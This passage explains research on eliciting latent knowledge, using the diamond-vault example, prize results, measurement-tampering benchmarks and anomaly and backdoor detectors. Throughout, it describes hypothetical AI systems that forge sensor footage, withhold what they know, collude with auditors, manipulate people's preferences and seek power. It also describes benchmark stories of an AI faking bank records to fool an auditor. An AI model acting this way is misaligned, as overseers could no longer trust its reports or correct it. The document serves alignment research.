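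A commenter on the announcement questioned whether the predictor would always contain the truth about the vault. If the tampering feeds the camera a perfect simulation of what people expect to see, the predictor's forecasts from then on are the same as they would be for a safe vault, so it may no longer distinguish the two. The reply was that the model brought the tampering about, and reasoned about it in order to predict that the vault would reach this state. That seems right for the moment of tampering, provided the predictor works through events as they unfold. But a predictor could instead have learned only that the footage nearly always looks fine. It could then forecast that the camera will show a diamond without representing what is in the room, and no reporter could extract the truth from it.

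### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. They can produce such cases by letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that they can understand everything that happens from the footage and the list of actions. The weak AI may sometimes interfere with the camera, but only in ways that people easily notice. Ideally, a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in hard ones. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" calls this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has the information and the reporter's most natural way to answer may be to put that information into words.

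However, two different reporters would do perfectly well in this training. A direct translator answers with what the predictor's internal model represents as true. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions, and answers with that.

Here is an invented example. People label 1,000 easy cases for training, and later the vault's AI finds a plan that nobody can follow.

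| Case | Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 training cases: the vault keeps the thief out | In the vault | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| 300 training cases: the thief takes it in plain view | Gone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| 100 training cases: the thief tapes a photo over the lens | Gone | A photo with tape around it | No | No |
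| After training: a complicated plan forges the footage perfectly | Gone | A diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so their loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, is zero. The labels therefore don't determine which reporter training produces. The reporters' answers differ only in the last row, where the footage fools people.

Adding cases like the last row to the training data doesn't help if the person labelling them is fooled too, because that person will answer "yes". If one such case were included, the direct translator would make one error in 1,001 and the human simulator would make none. Such labelling mistakes therefore push training towards the wrong reporter. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets them aside, partly because its authors see many plausible ways to reduce them, and partly because the two reporters still tie when every label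 is right.

The choice of reporter also determines which plan the search picks. Suppose one plan protects the diamond and succeeds 90% of the time. Another forges the footage, so the camera shows a diamond 99% of the time, although the diamond is still in the vault only 5% of the time. An owner who judges by footage alone will prefer the forgery, because it looks successful more often. A direct translator reduces the forgery's chance of approval to 5%, so the search picks the plan that protects the diamond. A human simulator leaves that chance at 99%, because it answers "yes" whenever the footage would convince a person. The search then still picks the forgery, and the owner has the reporter's false assurance as well as the forged footage.

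None of this shows that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues write only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they consider that reason enough to look for a better method. Their human simulator differs a little from the auditors in Christiano's story. The auditors learn to give whatever answer prevents trouble, whereas a human simulator will report a theft if a person watching the footage would notice it. It fails to report only the thefts that people would miss, which are the ones the owner most needs to hear about.

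### What the reporter has to translate

To make the difference between the reporters more precise, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the footage so far and the planned actions, then works out how likely each combination of values for the other variables is, including future footage.

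The people who label the cases also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and infers the diamond's location as a person would.

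An appendix contains a cleaner example based on the Game of Life, a mathematical toy in which cells on a grid live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They have learned to infer objects from these totals, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. Suppose somebody asks how likely this pattern is to be at a certain place. The direct translator adds up the probability of every history of the grid in which the pattern is there. The human simulator reduces each history to its totals and calculates how likely a person who saw them would think the pattern was there. Since many arrangements of cells have the same totals, the two answers can differ, even though every term in the example has an exact definition.

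"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" acknowledges that real models won't reason this neatly. A model might mix shortcuts with several kinds of reasoning, and use different ones in different situations. But its authors argue that a good training method should still work if the predictor happened to reason with a Bayes net, and they see no reason why a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train. Messiness might still postpone the problem. As a caricature, they suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might work for a messy AI with up to a trillion.

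A solution to ELK has to let the model answer questions without much extra training and without making it much slower or worse at its original task. Above all, the model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The authors put "knows" in quotation marks because they have no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. For now they rely on clear cases. If a model can discuss diamonds fluently and correctly predicts the footage that a fake diamond will produce, but still answers that the real one is in the room, they are confident that it has given an answer it knows to be wrong.

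Narrow elicitation also covers only plain questions that people already understand and whose answers are clear to anyone who knows what happened. In the discussion of ARC's announcement, Cotra gave the example of a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with some complicated new technology. People might never understand the technology, but the reporter would still have to tell them that the diamond was gone.

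The authors apply the same standard to ordinary objects. Suppose somebody secretly replaces your chair with one that looks identical. A model that described it as the same chair, unchanged because nothing had happened to it, would be plainly wrong, even if the model represents the world as constantly changing physical fields rather than as lasting objects like chairs. But the authors don't expect a clear answer if somebody replaces the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years.

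Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that strong optimisation could find the cases where the details of how people define "the same diamond" matter. The concern is fair, because a search that can't get a plain theft past the reporter might find a gradual replacement instead. Christiano and colleagues would rather begin with plain thefts, since the methods they know of fail even there. Much of what people in Christiano's story need to know is also fairly clear-cut, such as whether a city is safe. It may be less clear whether a factory full of unfamiliar components counts as a weapons factory.

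### Why the authors don't rely on more sensors

The vault's owner could install more cameras and point them at one another, making it hard to tamper with them all at once. The people watching the footage could pay closer attention, or someone could visit the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues consider many independent sensors a sensible precaution, but they give two reasons for not relying on them.

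ARC gives two reasons not to rely on adding more sensors. The first is that sensors may stop working against a sophisticated enough system following a complex enough plan. Nobody can know in advance whether they will keep working in practice, and ARC wants training methods that work even in the worst case. The second reason applies even if the sensors hold. An owner who has to keep adding cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unnecessarily dangerous and unstable position. ARC would rather avoid a world in which powerful AI systems look for plans to fool people and hold back critical information.

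The worst-case argument is mainly about how high to set the standard, and it doesn't show that sensors will fail. Someone protecting one vault for ten years could reasonably buy enough independent cameras to make deception not worthwhile. The worry about an arms race seems more persuasive, because the AI would still gain from any forgery the sensors missed, as in the middle of Christiano's story. With a direct translator, the vault's AI would gain nothing from forged footage, because the owner would reject the plan before the vault carried it out.

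Christiano's story relied most on a third reason, that people could score new sensors only by measurements they already had. That argument depends on machines designing the sensors, and the authors don't say who makes the vault's cameras. They do treat a human visitor as another sensor. In the worst case, described in a footnote, the vault's AI incapacitates the visitor, probably with help from other AI systems, and writes the visitor's report itself.

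The owner could also refuse to use an AI system that picks plans nobody understands. But if such systems are very effective, the authors expect strong incentives to build them, and somebody may deploy one despite the risks. The authors therefore want a solution that needs only a little more computing power than the unsafe system.

### What the vault keeps from the stories

| Element of the 2021 stories | In the vault? | What happens to it |
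|---|---|---|
| Plans nobody can follow | Yes | The vault's actions are too complicated for people to check step by step |
| Judgement by appearance | Yes | People rate the footage that the predictor forecasts |
| Knowledge inside the model | Yes | The predictor may represent the theft, and the reporter has to reveal it |
| Judgement in hindsight | Changed | People judge a plan's forecast results before the vault acts, with no later audits |
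| Rival firms | No | There is one owner with one AI system |
| Colluding auditors | No | Nobody audits the vault, though a footnote mentions help from other AI systems |
| Machine-built sensors | No | The example includes a camera but no account of who built it |
| States that cannot stop alone | No | Competition matters only as a reason to keep a solution cheap |

The vault example keeps what Christiano blamed for the disaster in his story, but almost nothing of what Critch blamed or of the Production Web. But one reply in the discussion of ARC's announcement does consider an AI that gets another AI to do the tampering. This would make the problem harder, but it might also help researchers, because the first AI would have to reason about what the second will do, and researchers could try to elicit that reasoning too.

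Christiano and colleagues chose such a simple example because, with one vault and a few variables, they can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to build and try out one. One person, the builder, proposes a method, and another, the breaker, describes a possible world in which it would produce a dishonest reporter. If the builder can't show that this world is implausible, the method fails and the builder has to propose another. If a method can't make the reporter honest even in this example, there is little reason to trust it in an economy full of AI systems.

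They focus on the worst case because they fear that a method that works for AI of about human ability could break down soon after AI passes that level, before anyone has time to develop another. People might get no clear warning until the danger was very close, and fast progress in AI would make this worse. They also think a worst-case method might be easier to find than one that works in practice, because they can improve it quickly on simple examples without waiting for experiments. Under these strict rules, the breaker doesn't have to show that a predictor is likely, so a method can fail because of a predictor that nobody will ever build.

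## How far the reporting problem has been solved

In January and February 2022, within weeks of publishing the problem, ARC offered prizes to anyone for training methods that would produce an honest version of the reporter, the component that gives people the information held in the predictor. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

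ARC paid for methods that survived every counterexample it had listed so far, so a prize didn't mean that a proposal worked. In its write-up, ARC sorts about 90% of the entries by the counterexamples that defeat them. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. If so many people working separately arrive at the same ideas, there are probably few easy ones left to find.

One winning proposal, by Sam Marks, penalises any reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the untouched room. The robber tries this ten times, raising the screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up entirely between two frames of video. An honest reporter says all ten times that the diamond is gone. A human simulator, which answers as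 a person watching the footage would, reports nine thefts and then a safe diamond, although the ninth and tenth attempts were almost identical.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its model of the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one of them hardly changes what is stored, but it can be the difference between a safe diamond and a stolen one. An honest reporter would have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty could be larger for it than for a human simulator. Requiring a smoother representation doesn't obviously help, because small changes in the world can also have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere completely different a few seconds later. ARC knew of no version of the penalty that avoided this problem. The penalty might still help with some real models, since they may not store sentences.

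### Whether the sensors agree for the normal reason

Later in 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was working on an approach that doesn't need a reporter to answer questions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from the fact that footage of a safe diamond has a specific pattern across millions of pixels, in which the views from different cameras fit together and the diamond stays where it was. If people have a set of cases without tampering, they can look for the reason the predictor's calculations produce this pattern. In a predictor that models physics in detail, the reason might be that light keeps bouncing off an arrangement of atoms that stays the same. When the vault's AI proposes a new plan and the predicted footage again shows a diamond, people check whether the same reason explains it. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspect.

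Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture stays the same, but only because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light the same way. Even a copy that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail the check. Normally the atoms stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement.

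This differs from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, because a plan can look ordinary and still fool the camera, or look strange and keep the diamond safe for the normal reason. ARC describes the task with a function *f*(*x*), such as how strongly the predictor expects the diamond to look safe under plan *x*. For a new plan *x*\*, the task is to find how much of the difference between *f*(*x*\*) and the training average comes from the factors that explain the variation in training.

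Suppose, for example, that the average is 0.70 and the new plan scores 0.95. If familiar factors, such as better locks, account for 0.05 of the difference, the other 0.20 needs a different explanation. People can run this check without matching the predictor's concepts to their own, which is a big advantage over a reporter. But they learn less from it, because an alarm shows only that something is different, not what happened or whether it is harmful.

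The plan also depends on a definition of "explanation" that ARC didn't have. Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that diamonds stay put, so ARC was looking for heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs and open to revision as people learn more. About a third of its research went into defining them and another third into using them to detect anomalies. Somebody would then have to find the explanations for a real model's behaviour, and ARC thought there was a good chance that no plan could achieve this.

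ARC also suggested easier problems that other researchers could try with real networks, such as detecting backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a certain trigger, such as a checkerboard in the corner of a picture, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Since researchers plant the backdoor themselves, they know exactly when the model is behaving abnormally.

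### A benchmark for faked measurements

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the first tests aimed directly at fooled sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets in which several measurements can all show success when the real outcome is failure.

| Dataset | What really happened | Measurements | One way to fake them all |
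|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list called the vault | The greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and the vault's printed contents | Leave an equally hard rock in the vault and rewrite the code that reports shine and contents |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches its profit target | The bank's website, a phone call to the bank, and the transaction records | Forge the website and the records, and deceive the auditor |
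| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition in a list of editing rules | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and film references | Let other rules on the list add the same features |
| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Double the first number instead of adding two numbers, when the tests try only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 |

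The generated stories come closest to the frauds in Christiano's plot. In one, an AI has to make $5 billion in two months and plans to convince its overseers that it has succeeded, using a fake bank website, a deceptive email to the auditor and a network of invented transactions. But nobody carries out these plans. GPT-4 wrote the stories and also judged what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there, so the "truth" in this dataset is GPT-4's reading of a story.

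Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder untrusted part, where they sometimes don't. A detector can learn from the measurements in both parts but has no access to the truth about the untrusted cases. The diamond dataset's training data contains 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 8,000 of the untrusted programs, all three measurements correctly show a diamond. In another 2,000, all three show a diamond even though it is gone, and in 3,000 the measurements contradict one another.

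Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the measurements. Their best methods then use a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. They score each method by its AUROC, which is how often it ranks a real success above a faked one in a random pair. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

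| Method | How it works | Score on the diamond dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | Learns to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones whose measurements contradict one another | 0.93 |
| Dirtiness probe | Learns to tell trusted from untrusted cases, using only those where every measurement shows success | 0.91 |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Retrains the model to predict whether all the measurements show success, but leaves out the untrusted cases where they do | 0.89 |

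The consistency probe learns from failed forgeries, in which one measurement still reveals the tampering, and has no examples known to be successful forgeries. The researchers hope that successful forgeries look similar to failed ones inside the model. On the diamond dataset they mostly do, even when they use tricks that the researchers left out of training.

A score of 0.93 still leaves room for many errors. If the scores of real and faked successes followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that stopped 95% of the fakes would also reject about a third of the real successes. If fakes were as common as in the training data, 200 of every 1,000 cases in which every measurement shows a diamond would be fake. The cut-off would let through 10 of those fakes and about 540 real successes, reducing the share of fakes from 20% to about 2%. That would be very useful for deciding which results to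 reward in training, but it would be poor protection if a single missed fake could be disastrous.

The other three datasets were harder. On the generated stories, the consistency probe did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On the text dataset, the consistency probe beat the simple methods that Roger and colleagues used for comparison, but did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no new method beat the simple ones. The underlying model also predicted the test results poorly on that dataset (0.77 on the same scale), so it may have lacked the information needed to identify the wrong programs.

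Even the diamond result needs some caution. Roger and colleagues say in one place that these scores are close to those of a probe trained on the true answers, and in another that they are not. When they replaced Python's keywords with random letters, the scores hardly changed, which suggests the detectors relied mostly on patterns in the generated data rather than on the model's understanding of code. The models were also small, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Most importantly for Christiano's story, the benchmark included no system that was trying to evade the detector. A system that lost reward whenever a probe flagged its plans might learn to tamper in ways the probe missed.

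### Why tampering might be easier to catch than other secrets

Roger and colleagues argue that people may be able to detect tampering even if they can't get a model to reveal arbitrary knowledge, partly because clumsy tampering leaves evidence. If an AI hacks one of two cameras, the footage conflicts, and if it hacks both badly, the picture looks fake. When an AI does the task honestly but badly, it usually fails, and all the measurements show the failure. A model that predicts measurements may therefore associate a tampering plan with the ways it could go wrong, even when it predicts that the plan will succeed. The consistency probe is meant to use that association.

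Their other reason is close to ARC's idea of a normal reason. When the diamond is there, its presence explains why the shine, the hardness and the printed contents all point to a diamond. When someone has faked all three, they agree because of three separate tricks. If the predictor works out whether the diamond is there and uses that result for every measurement, its calculations should be different when the measurements are faked. Exclusion fine-tuning is meant to use this difference, but it probably works for some other reason, since a simpler version without an important part of the method scored 0.90, about the same as the full one.

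Both arguments need several measurements, or one rich one such as a video, because a single yes-or-no reading can't contradict itself. Roger and colleagues call their view quite speculative and acknowledge a gap when more than one party has access to the sensors. If an outsider attacks the cameras and the owner's AI successfully defends them, the predictor may still represent an attack that could have left evidence, so this kind of detector might flag the honest defence as tampering.

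One proposal is to combine a good detector with many cheap measurements, taken perhaps within a week of an AI's actions. For a power plant, this could catch an AI that hacks the meters or secretly buys electricity instead of generating it. It would help less with work that people can't judge from concrete short-term results, such as research whose value becomes clear only when the whole problem is solved.

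*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post from the same group, compares tampering detection with a broader problem that researchers at OpenAI had studied. In that problem, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger one learns from them, in the hope that the stronger model will do better than its labels. The post argues that tampering detection is more likely to work, though a solution to the general problem would be worth more.

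### Training two answers and choosing between them

A newer method doesn't use the untrusted measurements, which might be forged. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the vault problem, in which labels can't separate two ideas that match perfectly in training. The method, ACE, therefore tries to learn both. It trains two classifiers that fit the labelled cases equally well, then shows them new, unlabelled cases. It picks the cases on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those.

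In the vault, one classifier might learn to detect whether the diamond is there, and the other whether the sensors show a diamond. ACE is competitive with earlier methods on the tampering benchmark, even though those methods were trained with more information.

Somebody still has to choose the right classifier. Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few correct labels from the new situations, but these are hard to get when the sensors mislead everyone. People could at least send inspectors where the classifiers disagree, which would be much less work than inspecting everything. They can also treat any disagreement as a warning without choosing a classifier.

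ACE also needs an assumption about how often the two ideas differ. In tests on other datasets, a version that assumed they differed in at least half of the new cases did badly when they differed less often. A version that assumed they differed in at least a tenth of cases beat all the other methods when the true share was a tenth, but it got worse as the share rose. An owner who doesn't know whether tampering affects one plan in ten or one in ten thousand would have trouble choosing which share to assume.

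### What good feedback can't guarantee

ACE has to learn both answers because feedback on the training cases can't separate them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proving that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training.

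They describe training with causal influence diagrams, graphs in which circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for the score an agent receives. An arrow shows that one thing influences another, or that the agent can see a fact when it decides. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather after reading a report on temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects those measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to the report. But the score can depend only on what the developers can observe, and they can't observe the sunshine, so no arrow runs from it to the score.

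An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it matches the agent's own best guess. Formally, *y* is an honest answer to a question about a fact *Y* if, for every other possible answer *y*′,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *y*′ | what the agent observes),

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on an assistant's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The definition also allows an agent that thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is safe to answer "it is safe" and stop there. The owner of the vault would certainly want to hear about the other 40%.

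If an agent is capable enough and has enough information to work out the answer, its honest answer will be the true one. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always tell which answers were true. Friedl and colleagues consider two cases where they can't.

In one case, the person or system evaluating the answers makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the best possible score then gives the evaluator's answer, even when it believes something else. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm because an agent can't learn to copy them.

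In the other case, the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in situations outside it. Suppose an engineer correctly labels thousands of short programs as working or broken, but would miss certain subtle bugs that none of them contain. One agent learns to tell whether a program works, and another learns to predict what the engineer will say. Both get perfect scores in training, because their answers differ only when a program has a bug the engineer would miss. If the training strategy selects agents only by score, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's answers.

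The proof is essentially a more general form of the argument about the two reporters, and its main benefit is that it makes the assumptions explicit. It assumes that training favours neither agent, or at least that the developers can't rule either one out. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, perhaps because they are simpler, and the proof doesn't rule out a method that reliably favours honest ones. So despite the paper's title, the theorem doesn't make honesty impossible or even unlikely. But perfect scores on checked answers can't by themselves show that an agent will be honest about the rest.

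The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out ontology identification, the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones, which ARC considered the core of the problem. Dropping the assumption would probably make honest reporting harder. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest research into feedback based on a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

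Access to a model's internals isn't enough on its own, since ARC's two reporters both have it and still score equally well in training. A useful method has to use something inside the model to tell them apart. The consistency probe tries to use the traces of failed attempts to fake sensor readings, and mechanistic anomaly detection tries to use a change in the reason the sensors agree.

### How well detectors read the internals

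Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, tested many anomaly detectors on models that they had trained to reason in two different ways (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*). The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, capital cities and city populations. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another, such as "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule on hard questions with names that were new to them.

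In the original version, all the normal prompts said "Alice" and all the faulty ones said "Bob", so a detector could do well by relying on the name. Adding more names usually made detection harder, sometimes much harder. A detector for fooled sensors could easily get a misleadingly high score in the same way, by relying on a superficial feature that happens to accompany tampering in the test.

Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.94 on a Mistral model but 0.79 on a Meta model. Other detectors scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on the Mistral model. On subjects other than arithmetic, average scores for the Meta model were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

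Those averages come from the easier of two settings, in which the detector could also use the test cases, without labels showing which were faulty. This setting suits a company that collects suspicious cases over time and keeps improving its detector. Scores were modestly lower in the harder setting, where the detector has only normal cases to work from and must flag the first abnormal one. A society trying to stop the seizure at the end of Christiano's story would be in the harder setting, because it would have no earlier seizure to learn from.

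The method with the best recent scores makes many small changes to a model's weights and measures how its performance shifts (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*). Many other detectors look for patterns in activations, and an attacker can defeat them by crafting inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations normal. Suppose a model labels two pictures "aeroplane", one because it recognises the wings and the other because a checkerboard in the corner triggers a backdoor. A change that makes the model worse at recognising wings will hurt its performance on ordinary aeroplanes and on the first picture, but will hardly affect the second.

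The method measures how closely the model's error on a new input rises and falls with its error on a small set of trusted examples. It doesn't need the right answer for the new input, because it measures the error against the model's own original answer. If no trusted example moves with the new input, the model is probably using some other mechanism. Keenan and colleagues approximate the shared movement of two errors as

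Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ *g*ᵀ Σ *g*′,

where *g* and *g*′ show how each error responds to small changes in the weights. Σ gives more importance to changes that hardly affect the trusted examples. A backdoor has to leave normal performance alone, so they expect it to depend mainly on weights that can change without affecting the trusted examples. Its *g* then has little in common with that of a trusted example, and the result is close to zero.

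On language models with several kinds of backdoor, the method consistently scored at least 0.98 AUROC, even when the models had been altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations. On image models, it averaged 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. The image scores use a different measure, which combines how well a defence stops attacks with how little it disturbs normal use.

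These results are much better than those for the quirky models, but a planted backdoor may be easier to detect than a fooled camera. A trigger has nothing to do with aeroplanes, so a model can handle it with a separate mechanism. To predict forged footage, a model would probably reuse much of what it has learned about robbers, light and cameras, so its mechanisms for real and forged footage might overlap. Preliminary evidence also suggests that the method flags pictures simply because they are unlike the trusted ones. In an economy where new kinds keep appearing, it could raise many alarms about harmless new factories.

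None of these detectors can tell the owner what happened to the diamond. Methods that turn activations into text come closer to the reporter that ARC wanted. Friedl and colleagues mention activation oracles, which are language models trained to explain what another model's activations mean. But researchers can check an explanation only when they have another way to know what the activations represent. If they reward explanations for sounding right, they could end up training a fluent human simulator.

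## What honest reporting would and would not fix among many actors

Nobody has a method for getting a model to report all the important information it has. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that this problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), has a worst-case solution. The ELK report still discusses how people could use a solution, mostly in its appendices. It focuses on one person and one AI system but also considers rivals, because an honest system protects nobody if dishonest ones take over everything around it.

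### Rivals and influence

The proposal is for an AI system to keep people safe and gain influence that they can use later, once they have worked out what they want, rather than to decide for them what a good future looks like. To choose between possible futures, a person asks plain questions about how the next 24 hours would go, such as whether they will eat or come to harm. They then pick the future self they would most trust to make the next choice. That future self picks another, and so on. Narrow elicitation might be enough for every step, because nobody has to judge the distant future from today.

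A system like this has to plan for the distant future only if it has a rival that seeks power. If no system can gain lasting influence, an aligned system loses nothing by looking after people from day to day. If an unaligned system can gain such influence, the authors expect an equally capable aligned system to reason about power the same way. The aligned system would need to understand only a little more, chiefly that people will be unhappy if they end up powerless. Christiano calls roughly this idea "strategy stealing", because the aligned system copies whatever would have worked for its rival.

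Besides being honest, the aligned system must be as smart as its rivals, reasonably good at predicting people, and able to keep people safe while competing for resources. A footnote extends the argument almost word for word to AI that acts for a group, such as a firm or a neighbourhood. That extension seems too quick, because a firm's AI could answer every question truthfully while keeping the shareholders safe and gaining influence for them at everyone else's expense.

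"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that a worst-case solution to ELK would make people significantly more likely to survive if AI advances quickly or humanity fails to coordinate its response, but it doesn't claim that ELK would make a competitive world safe. Even a perfect version of the paper's plan might produce a system that behaves well in training and seeks power afterwards, though the paper says similar techniques would probably help with that.

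### Manipulation that an honest reporter would miss

Suppose somebody asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, but only because tiny machines in his brain nudged him. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would let a reporter put this down to chance, since narrow elicitation doesn't cover causes that people have no concepts for. But if a machine had replaced the part of Bob's brain that remembers capital cities and made him say "Paris", a reporter would be wrong to say he learned it at school, which is how people ordinarily explain such an answer.

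A clever manipulator can work entirely through events that people attribute to chance. The ELK report imagines a ten-second advert by a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world. Five years later, somebody who watched it decides to spend their life making paperclips. The viewer is healthy and free, and an honest reporter would confirm this.

One tentative proposal is to compare all the adverts the viewer might have seen. Suppose, for illustration, that the viewer had no reason to prefer any of 1,000 adverts, and that after watching any one of 999 of them, they would have considered a life of paperclips a waste. The opinion they form after watching the remaining advert then deserves little weight, and nobody has to know how the manipulation works to discount it.

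This comparison is harder when the advert comes from a rival's AI. The viewer's own system has to work out what would have happened if the rival had acted differently, and it may know that the rival exists but not which options the rival considered. The authors think that solving narrow ELK could well leave this counterfactual problem open.

Averages can also mislead, because if most changes to the air would slowly drive people mad, staying sane is the unusual outcome. The AI would therefore have to keep people in conditions they are adapted to, perhaps by agreeing with other AI systems to change things slowly. So even a plan for one owner and one system may require an agreement with others.

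In later comments, Christiano said ARC hoped to use ELK to tell people anything important a system knew before they rated its proposed actions. Training would then favour the actions they liked. He agreed that ELK wouldn't directly prevent manipulation. If people wait for the results before rating an action, a system can score well by changing what they like, so they need to judge the predicted results before it acts. People in Christiano's story judge in hindsight. If they added honest reporters but kept judging in hindsight, systems could no longer score well by forging footage, but they could still do so by changing people's tastes to suit the results.

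Christiano would look ahead only in short steps, so that someone in 2028 judges whether 2029 looks good and someone in 2029 judges 2030. He would also have people choose in advance which influences to accept, instead of checking each one for manipulation. He conceded that this may be hard, because people form their views partly through others who compete with them and have their own AI advisers.

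Christiano had already discussed this kind of attack with Wei Dai in the comments on his story. Wei Dai imagined telling an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Wei Dai's name, perhaps for years, until Christiano adopted some ideology. Christiano's defence was to have his own assistant estimate what he would conclude after careful reflection. If both assistants can foresee that a message will raise his confidence in the ideology from 30% to 50%, his assistant disregards the rise and the sender gains nothing.

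But Christiano's assistant also learns from what other people think, and an attacker who knows more about those people could still mislead it. He expected senders to face legal liability or put down deposits, so that even a failed attack would cost them something. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, although it didn't look especially hard in principle.

### Five cases with an honest reporter

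If researchers solved ELK, any owner could cheaply add a direct translator to a model and question the translator before the model acts, but outsiders could question it only if the owner or the law allowed them to. The 2021 stories contain no such translators, so their plots can only suggest what would change.

An AI adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme can probably foresee that the client won't get it back. A client who asks beforehand can refuse to invest, even if no other adviser in the country has an honest reporter. Asking doesn't help if the adviser's model predicts a high balance without working out where the money comes from. The fund's own system almost certainly has that information, but the client has no right to question it. Regulators with that right could close the fund before many people lose money.

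When a factory's system colludes with its auditors, the factory's reporter could tell the owner about it, and the auditors' reporters could tell the audit firm. One honest side may be enough, as one honest roaster was in the simulated coffee trade. But the owner in Christiano's story was a victim of the fraud, whereas an owner who hoped to sell the factory might welcome a great fourth quarter and not want to ask about it.

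In the war game, a commander who questions the planning system before the battle can learn that its plan lets the enemy take the city as long as the reports look good. Once the fighting starts, answers from the city travel over the same link as the pictures, so the enemy can replace both. The enemy's honest reporters don't help the defenders, because only the enemy's commanders can question them.

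The attackers seize the sensors by exploiting weaknesses that machines build into them. With an honest reporter, people could judge a new camera design by asking whether anyone could use it to hide a disaster, in addition to making their usual measurements. The reporter might give different answers for two cameras with identical readings. If every builder asked this question, the attackers would lose many of the weaknesses they rely on.

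Even if only some builders asked their systems, a capable, honest one might predict the seizure, and its owner would have much better reason to believe it than people had for believing the watchdogs. But many of the vulnerable cameras and datacentres would belong to others, who might dismiss the warning as a rival's attempt to make trouble.

Narrow elicitation might not settle whether the companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* serve people or merely appease them, but it would cover whether people will have enough drinking water in 30 years. If every company had an honest reporter and its model had forecast a shortage, every board could learn of the danger, but no board could remove it alone. If only some companies had reporters, those whose boards acted on the warning would slow down and lose business to the rest.

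| Case | Who has the knowledge | Who may ask | Who can act | If every firm has honest reporters | If only some do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponzi scheme | The fund's system, and probably the adviser's | The client asks the adviser; the fund's managers, or regulators with a legal right, ask the fund | The client and regulators | Clients who ask stay out, and regulators can close the fund early | Clients with honest advisers stay out, and others lose money |
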